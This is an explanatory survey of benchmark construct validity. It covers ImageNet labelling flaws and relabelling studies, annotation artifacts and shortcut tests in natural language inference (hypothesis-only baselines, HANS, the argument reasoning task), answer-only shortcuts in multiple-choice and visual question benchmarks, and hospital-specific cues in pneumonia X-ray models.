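Which of these results count as construct failures depends on what ImageNet accuracy is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure how well models recognise everyday objects in web photographs, the lack of improvement on retinal and skin lesion images as ImageNet accuracy rises is no evidence that it fails. ImageNet contains no such images, and anyone who expected its scores to predict performance on these tasks was claiming too much. The same applies to the results for image generators and primate brains.

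Many researchers, however, made a broader claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe ImageNet as the field's stand-in for progress on image classification in general, and grading photographs of retinas is image classification. Under that claim, the blindness data show a construct failure, since ImageNet accuracy rose by more than ten points with almost no gain on retina grading, which still had room for improvement. The power-line reversal similarly refutes the claim that ImageNet identifies better architectures for any set of images, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that ImageNet identifies architectures that are good at telling many classes apart.

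Kornblith and colleagues identified training choices that slightly raised ImageNet accuracy but made the features much worse for recognising flowers, pets and other ordinary subjects. If the construct is learning useful visual features, this is a construct failure even on web photographs like those in ImageNet, so narrowing the claim to such photographs does not avoid it. The failure mainly affects people who use the features unchanged.

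Gains on ImageNet carried over to ImageNot, so the low scores on ImageNot are not a construct failure. Nearly every model did well on the satellite and concrete images, so those results can't show whether gains carry over.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether a model's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its score on a given one, after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. It did for every dataset except the satellite images. This suggests that the problem with the broad claim is more than a few odd datasets. Some models seem to be better at practical images in general, in a way that ImageNet accuracy does not capture, and Fang and colleagues propose using the average over all six datasets as a benchmark.

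## What ImageNet's labels reward

A model scores a point on ImageNet when its label matches the dataset's. Each photograph has exactly one label, and the labelling procedure often left out other correct answers. A model trained on these labels can learn which answer the procedure tends to produce, and so raise its score without getting better at recognising objects.

### How each photograph got its label

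*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ImageNet team collected and labeled photographs. They took class names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered them into image search engines in several languages. Mechanical Turk workers then looked at the results for one class at a time and marked every photograph that contained an object of that class, however cluttered the scene. A photograph with enough votes entered the dataset with the searched class as its label.

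ImageNet's workers answered yes or no to whether a photograph matched a given label, rather than choosing which of the 1,000 classes fitted it best. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out that the workers did not know what the other classes were. When Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same yes/no question about other plausible labels, some other label got at least as many votes as the official one for nearly 40% of photographs.

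Sometimes the same picture turned up in two searches. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found 797 validation photographs (the ones researchers use for testing) that also appear in the training set, each with a different label there. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 photographs and found only five wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any ImageNet class. Much of the difference probably comes from how strictly each group checked. One photograph of a snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper", which most people would accept. Volkov and colleagues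 traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a similar-looking American species.

### A photograph with seven correct labels

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists seven ImageNet classes visible in one ImageNet photograph of a desk with a computer on it: mouse, desk, desktop computer, lamp, studio couch, monitor and computer keyboard. The official label is "monitor", so "desk" is a mistake under top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first answer. A model that recognised all seven objects and named one at random would be marked correct one time in seven.

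The ImageNet competition's five-guess rule, known as top-5 accuracy, partly fixes this. Five different guesses picked at random from the seven correct labels would include "monitor" 71% of the time. But the extra guesses also help on photographs of a single object, where they aren't needed. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that can't distinguish between them can guess all five and get full marks.

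Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured both distortions. Three of them checked every distinct answer that 72 models gave for about 40,000 photographs, about 180,000 answers in all. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs. For the median model, multi-label accuracy, which accepts any of the correct labels, was 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5.

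### New labels for the same photographs

Beyer and colleagues asked whether researchers had begun to overfit to ImageNet's labelling procedure. They collected new labels for the existing validation photographs.

Beyer and colleagues used 19 varied models to generate suggested labels, then used 256 expert-labelled photographs to narrow these to six models whose combined suggestions still included 97% of the correct labels. They kept the official label where all the models' predictions matched it. For each of the other 24,889 photographs, five crowd workers looked at up to eight suggestions side by side and judged whether each object was present. A statistical method then combined their judgements, accounting for each worker's error rate. Beyer and colleagues dropped the 3,163 photographs left with no label. A model's accuracy under the new labels is how often its top prediction is one of the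 accepted labels.

Each additional point of accuracy under the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points under the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

| | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

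Noisy Student, the best single model, matched the new labels slightly better than the original labels did.

The fall from 0.86 to 0.51 somewhat exaggerates the change, because strong models have fewer errors left to remove under the new labels. Percentage reductions in errors are a fairer comparison. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, errors fell by 45% under the original labels and 54% under the new ones. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, they fell by 51% and 45%, respectively. The later progress therefore looks smaller under the new labels, but by less than the fall from 0.86 to 0.51 suggests. Mistakes in the new labels may also lower the best models' scores.

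### How a model can predict the label

Suppose that pictures of a computer on a desk make up 90% of the photographs in the class "desktop computer", 40% of those in "monitor" and 20% of those in "desk", and that the classes are equally large. All three objects are visible in every such picture. A model that picks one of the three at random matches the official label a third of the time. A model that always answers "desktop computer" matches it more often:

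0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 60%

Both models recognise the same objects, but the second has also learned which search most likely found the picture. Ordinary training encourages this because the training labels come from the same procedure.

To look for this in real models, Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the official label if it chose at random among the correct labels. For "desktop computer", the figure is 30%. VGG-16, a network from 2014, reached 60%, and Noisy Student reached 71%. A model could do well on this one class by never answering "monitor", but the best models also beat random choice across the whole set of 253 classes in which the official label is often one of several correct ones. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labelling, though they do not estimate how large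 that fraction is.

A more innocent explanation is that models beat a random choice by naming the most prominent object. Many photographs of convertibles also show a car wheel, which is another ImageNet class, and almost anyone would answer "convertible". Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation by asking workers to choose the main object in 10,000 photographs. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from several classes, and in nearly a third of those, most workers chose a main object other than the official label. Models still matched the official label in this last group much more often than a random choice among the objects would.

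One of their examples is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. In photographs from that class, people tend to see a military uniform as the main object, but models predict "pickelhaube". The models have probably learned that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform".

This advantage would persist on new photographs labelled in the same way, so it is not test-set overfitting, although Beyer and colleagues call it overfitting. If ImageNet is meant to measure object recognition, the part of a gain that comes from predicting the search term is a construct failure. The labels cause top-1 accuracy to understate how often models name something that is in the photograph, and to overstate some of the progress among the better models.

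### Human accuracy and the remaining errors

Shankar and colleagues also took the test themselves. Five of them studied the classes, wrote a guide to the difficult distinctions and labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. On the ImageNet photographs, the best person had a multi-label accuracy of 97.3% and the best model had 95.5%. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds. For the 590 classes of inanimate objects, four of the five people scored above 98% on the ImageNet photographs, while the best model scored 95%.

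Each of the five people had scores on the two sets within a point of each other, but models still scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2. Better labels therefore explain only part of the original drop of 11 to 14 points. Photographs that nobody could name can't explain the rest, although some photographs may be harder for models without being harder for people.

By 2022 the best models had overtaken the best person. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five inspect all 676 apparent errors of a model with a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%. In 298 cases, or 44%, the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the official label was faulty. For example, the model answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough". The panel classed about 40% of the remaining 378 errors as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong, as when the model mistook pieces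 of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

With the corrected labels, the model's accuracy rose to 97.9%. On the 1,000 ImageNet photographs that people had also labelled, it scored 97.8% and the best person 97.4%, though the person was still more accurate on objects. The model's figure may be slightly too high, because the panel reviewed only apparent errors and so missed any case where the model and the official label agreed on a wrong answer.

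As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. This is a problem for harder benchmarks built from photographs that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of this kind with 10,980 images, and estimates that at least a third of its labels are wrong.

### Relabelling in 2026

If some models have learned to predict ImageNet's labels, models that never trained on those labels should benefit more when the labels are corrected. Volkov and colleagues could test this on recent models. They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related classes and marked every object that stood out. A third of the photographs showed more than one class.

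The table gives results for some of the models tested. The first three were trained on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP 2 was trained on captioned pictures, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are language models that can also process images. The last column covers 2,763 photographs whose single correct label differs from the original.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was wrong |
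|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

The new labels cut GPT-5.4's deficit against EVA-02 by about a quarter. EVA-02's own score barely rose, even though the new scoring accepts any of several correct answers. The last column suggests that models trained on ImageNet's labels reproduce some of the mistakes in them. It does not show that GPT-5.4 is better at recognising objects, because a model that repeats the original label on these photographs is wrong by definition. The annotators also saw suggestions from other models while they worked, including language models in a later round of checks, and this may have tilted the new labels towards such models.

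### Why new photographs repeat the fault

ImageNetV2 could not have revealed any of this, because each of its photographs also has a single label that came from a search. So the fact that gains carried over fully to ImageNetV2 does not contradict the smaller gains that Beyer and colleagues found after relabeling the old photographs.

Several studies confirm that the rebuilt set, ImageNetV2, has the same faults. Vasudevan and colleagues inspected 100 of their model's apparent errors on it and found that 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels, close to the 44% on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs have wrong labels. Photographs with several correct labels are also common, though estimates vary widely with the method. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts their share at about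 48% in ImageNetV2 and 16% in ImageNet, and cites an earlier sample with shares of 34% and 30%.

### Rankings under the new labels

Relabelling has barely changed the ranking of models. Beyer and colleagues published accuracy on the original and revised labels for 29 models, and only two pairs of adjacent models swap places. Shankar and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relationship between top-1 and multi-label accuracy. Most of the difference between weak and strong models therefore reflects real ability to recognise objects, and the labelling faults mainly affect the size of the gaps.

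The evidence is weaker for the photographs with wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels it could correct, and the models' ranking changed drastically when the corrected labels replaced the originals. But there were fewer than 1,500 of these photographs, too few to affect the overall ranking much.

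Rankings are also less stable when the models were trained differently. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared 13 models on new labels for 625 of the classes. The top two and bottom six kept their places, but the five in between moved by up to two places. The two that fell were EfficientNetV2 and a version of DINOv3 that classifies a picture by finding similar ones in ImageNet's training set. The three that rose were all SigLIP models, which had learned from captions. ImageNet scores are therefore a good guide to which of two similarly trained models recognises objects better, but they give models trained on ImageNet's labels a small unfair advantage.

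## Language inference models that exploit annotation artifacts

ImageNet's collection procedure left patterns that models could use instead of recognising objects. Language datasets can have the same fault when paid writers write the examples. Writers asked to produce a certain kind of sentence fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of what the sentences mean.

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the only hard machine learning problem in this task is working out what sentences mean. They therefore consider the task a good benchmark for general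 language understanding, the construct it is meant to measure.

### How paid writers produced the examples

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli et al., 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers were shown captions of photographs, without the photographs. For each, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The workers produced about 570,000 pairs of sentences.

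Williams and colleagues used nearly the same method for MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs. Their 387 workers wrote hypotheses for premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports.

In both projects, four more workers labelled each test pair, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of pairs. The individual labels are therefore mostly sound, and the annotation artifacts show up only across many examples.

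### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

Nobody can know whether "A man is sleeping" follows from a premise without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently did the same with a neural network. A model that sees only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline. The table compares these baselines with always giving the most common label. MultiNLI's matched test set uses the same genres as its training set, and its mismatched test set uses five others.

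| Test | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Some words in a hypothesis strongly predict its label. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". A writer who needs a false caption can contradict almost any activity by saying that the person is asleep. "Cat" also predicted contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

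Gururangan and colleagues found similar habits for the other labels. Writers made true captions by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog" or "instrument" for "guitar". They made neutral captions by adding a detail or a reason, so words like "tall" and "because" suggest that label. Neutral captions also tended to be longer. The example in SNLI's instructions includes "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"), which may have encouraged some of these habits.

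A model can score well without the premise for reasons other than writers' habits. Poliak and colleagues tested models that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six of them the models did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, their model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that saw both sentences. That dataset's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge without a premise. On another dataset, the model seems to have used bad grammar as a cue. A program had made many of the non-entailed sentences by swapping in a wrong word, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations".

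To find out how much full models depended on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right were "easy", and the rest were "hard". They then tested three leading models that read both sentences:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
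| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop of about 20 points or more supports this, but it probably overstates the problem. The hard examples are those the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so their cues often point to the wrong label. A model that partly follows cues will therefore score below its real ability on them, as in the earlier worked example with a misleading cue. These models still got about 70% of the hard SNLI examples right, while a model that ignored the premise as the classifier does would get none right.

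The table also shows that errors on SNLI fell from DAM to DIIN by 13% on the easy examples and 11% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, they fell by 16% and 19%. The artifacts inflated all three models' scores, but the progress from one model to the next does not seem to have come mainly from exploiting them.

### Why the official test sets contained the same cues

The hypothesis-only classifiers learned their cues from the training sets and scored well on the official test sets, so the cues must be in both. This is to be expected from how the datasets were built. Bowman and colleagues took SNLI's training and test pairs from the same pool of workers' sentences, and Williams and colleagues chose MultiNLI's test examples at random within each genre. Both teams kept each premise within a single set, which prevents a model from benefiting from premises it has already seen but does not keep the same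 writers' habits from appearing in both training and test sets.

MultiNLI's mismatched test set deliberately takes its premises from new genres, but it did not expose the fault either. Workers wrote its hypotheses to order in the same way, and accuracy without the premise fell by less than two points from the matched test to the mismatched one. Williams and colleagues reported that ESIM, which reads both sentences, scored 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched one. A reader could easily have taken these scores as evidence that the model's understanding carried over to new kinds of text.

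### Breaking the word-overlap shortcut

Some shortcuts need both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't find them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In MultiNLI's training set, they found 2,158 pairs in which this rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. They built a test called HANS around three versions of the rule:

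- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

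HANS has 30,000 pairs, which McCoy and colleagues generated from 30 sentence templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of them and the wrong one in the other half. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. The ranges cover the three versions of the rule:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
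|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| ESIM, which reads words in order | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| SPINN, which uses grammatical structure | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |

Splitting the HANS results by correct label shows that BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time, although its overall average of about 55% looks like guessing. People do not make this mistake, as Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

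McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs built from the same templates as HANS. The retrained model got almost every HANS pair right, but accuracy on MultiNLI's own test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A fresh MultiNLI test set would therefore hardly have distinguished the two versions, even though one no longer predicted entailment just because two sentences shared words.

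But the extra training probably also taught BERT a new shortcut, that passive premises never entail anything. When the researchers excluded pairs with an entailing passive premise from that training, BERT got all of those pairs wrong. On an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

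Chance also affects which rule a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but it ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

### The altered argument test

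The argument reasoning comprehension task seemed much harder than ordinary inference. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

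*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reports that a simple language model did no better than chance on the test set. It concludes that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". In a later competition, only one system exceeded 60% accuracy. BERT then reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people.

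Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world. They trained it on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and it still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not". It appears in just one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that warrant is the right one 61% of the time. Following this cue and guessing on the other items would give an accuracy of

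0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50% ≈ 57%

The same rule would score only about 52% on the test set alone, so BERT must have used other cues as well. Niven and Kao found several, including "is", "do" and "are".

The altered test removes all such cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right answer. For example, if the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every warrant is right once and wrong once, so any rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, still trained on examples with the original cues, averaged 50% and reached 53% in its best run.

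The fall from near-human accuracy is a little less dramatic than the 77% suggests, because that was the best test score from 20 training runs and the median was 71%. Niven and Kao also go slightly too far when they conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", since a model with a weak grasp of arguments might still follow a cue whenever the two conflict. Some of the negated arguments are also awkward, such as the one that uses people's freedom to avoid Google as a reason to call it a harmful monopoly, and Niven and Kao give no human scores for the negated set. But BERT's gain over earlier systems disappeared once the cues were balanced, so there is no sign that better comprehension produced any of it, which makes this a very clear case of construct failure.

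### Whether models use the shortcuts that exist

A partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on the full input may not use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to teaching a person, who has to rely on the shortcut if the premises are hidden but may learn the task properly if they are shown.

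They tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They took 300 SNLI examples that a simple model had got right, most likely thanks to cues, and rewrote each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" became true when they changed the premise to put the girl in the Sahara instead of a green field. RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited pairs right, compared with 16% for a simple classifier that was given both sentences but relied mostly on counts of words and short phrases.

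RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but the "they don't" in the paper's title is too strong. Accuracy was 18 points lower on the edited examples than on ordinary SNLI examples, and only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a larger study from the following year, reports that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

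A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model performs poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with an artificial dataset that has one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that the label can be predicted only from both words together. Real data has milder versions of such shortcuts. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. If that noun is "camera", for example, "The young boy is crying" is probably a contradiction, because children in captions usually smile at cameras.

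### What a low score on an adversarial test means

HANS and the altered argument test are adversarial tests, designed to make a suspected shortcut fail. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) points out that a model may fail such a test because it lacks an ability or because its training data didn't cover the cases it tests. The paper suggests fine-tuning the model on a few examples from the test to see whether it recovers. BERT needed far more than a few examples to recover on HANS, but its recovery suggests that much of the problem was in the MultiNLI training data.

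Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects more strongly to tests made up of examples that some model got wrong, because that model scores zero by construction and similar models will do badly too, however capable they are. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, likewise argue that replacing ordinary benchmarks with adversarial ones obscures the abilities people want to measure. The objection applies to the "hard" part of SNLI, which contains only a classifier's mistakes. It applies much less to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues wrote its templates to test a stated hypothesis and did not select pairs that BERT got wrong.

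HANS tests sentences that are rare in MultiNLI, so a model could fail it and still handle most ordinary pairs. That failure may not matter to someone who wants to classify more sentences like MultiNLI's, but a model that can't tell who paid whom hardly supports a claim about language understanding.

Bowman also complains that researchers cite the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. HANS is a good example of why this is a mistake. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested models of different sizes after one and six passes through the MultiNLI training data. The HANS columns cover only the lexical overlap pairs:

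| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT, base size | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa, large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

For the smaller BERT, longer training mostly changed how often it predicted "entailment". Its accuracy rose 40 points where the shortcut fails but fell 35 where it works, so its average stayed close to 50%. RoBERTa did improve, because it learned to reject the pairs where the shortcut fails while still accepting those where it works. MultiNLI accuracy reflected little of this improvement. It rose by only 3.4 points between RoBERTa's weakest and strongest versions, while accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails rose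 by 83.

Some later models still have not solved HANS. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), GPT-4 got at least 94% of the entailed pairs right in every condition, but its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs ranged from 35% to 94%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Since only half of the pairs are entailments, their accuracy was at most about 55%.

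### Answering without the question or the image

Most current benchmarks for language models use other formats, and many have similar gaps. The multiple-choice equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline shows a model the answer options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained models to answer this way. They reached 87% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, where guessing would give 25%. They reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version that had looked better when researchers only prompted models without the question. Prompting had missed cues that the trained models found, just as a weak baseline missed cues that a stronger model found in the argument task.

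A model that chooses the right answer without seeing the question may still be using some of the knowledge the question was meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and use what it knows about recycling to choose the can. To separate these cases, the toolkit has models guess the missing question and checks whether they got it right.

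Some evidence suggests that recent gains do not come from exploiting the answer options better. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared 12 language models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when the prompt contained the whole question, but in only 15 of 36 when it contained just the options. If reasoning helped mainly by exploiting the options, it should have helped about as often in both conditions.

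For questions about pictures, the equivalent test is to remove the picture. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports that leading models averaged 51% without the image and about 73% with it, while guessing would score 26%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64% without the image. The paper attributes these above-chance results to ordinary exam technique, such as ruling out options, rather than to contamination.

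*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish general knowledge from patterns specific to a dataset. The method trains a text-only model on some of the test questions and answers, then tests it on the rest. Any improvement must come from something the questions have in common. Training raised accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, two benchmarks with questions written from templates. It helped little on MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Knowledge and elimination therefore seem to help more on MMMU than dataset patterns do, but its scores can still overstate how well a model sees.

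Benchmarks that test whether models recognise unanswerable questions have had especially obvious cues. Designers often make these questions by deleting the right option or filling in a template, which changes the wording consistently. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that in one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, a classifier given only the question text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly.

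Dependence on the image can also vary widely within a single benchmark. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models on a set of spatial tasks with and without the images. Without them, accuracy fell by up to 60 points on some tasks but barely changed on three others. In a multiple-choice task about volume, where the layout of the options was fixed, Gemma 4 got every question right without the images. An average over all the tasks would combine scores that depend on vision with scores that don't.

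## Medical models that pass the test and fail in use

Medical datasets also contain giveaways, but these come from how hospitals work rather than from the habits of paid writers. A model might pass a medical test by relying on these giveaways and then fail in use. It may also fail because the patients differ from those in the test, or because helping them is a different task from the one tested. New examples from the test's own source would not expose any of these three problems.

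### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
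| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's rate was so high partly because most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Its X-rays were also labeled more liberally, as positive whenever a radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues set aside a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for testing and used all the Indiana patients as an external test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher pneumonia score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

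| Trained on | New NIH patients | New Mount Sinai patients | Both groups combined | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined patients but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two groups separately. The score is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. The combined test is easier because it includes pairs from different hospitals. In about three quarters of all its pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can get all of these pairs right without examining the lungs.

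The hospitals' disease rates show how much this cue is worth. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If a model ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ties count as half, its AUC is the average of these two shares:

(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but most regions of a typical NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source.

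To test whether networks exploit such differences, they drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. Pneumonia affected 5% of every combined sample, but they varied how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
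| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

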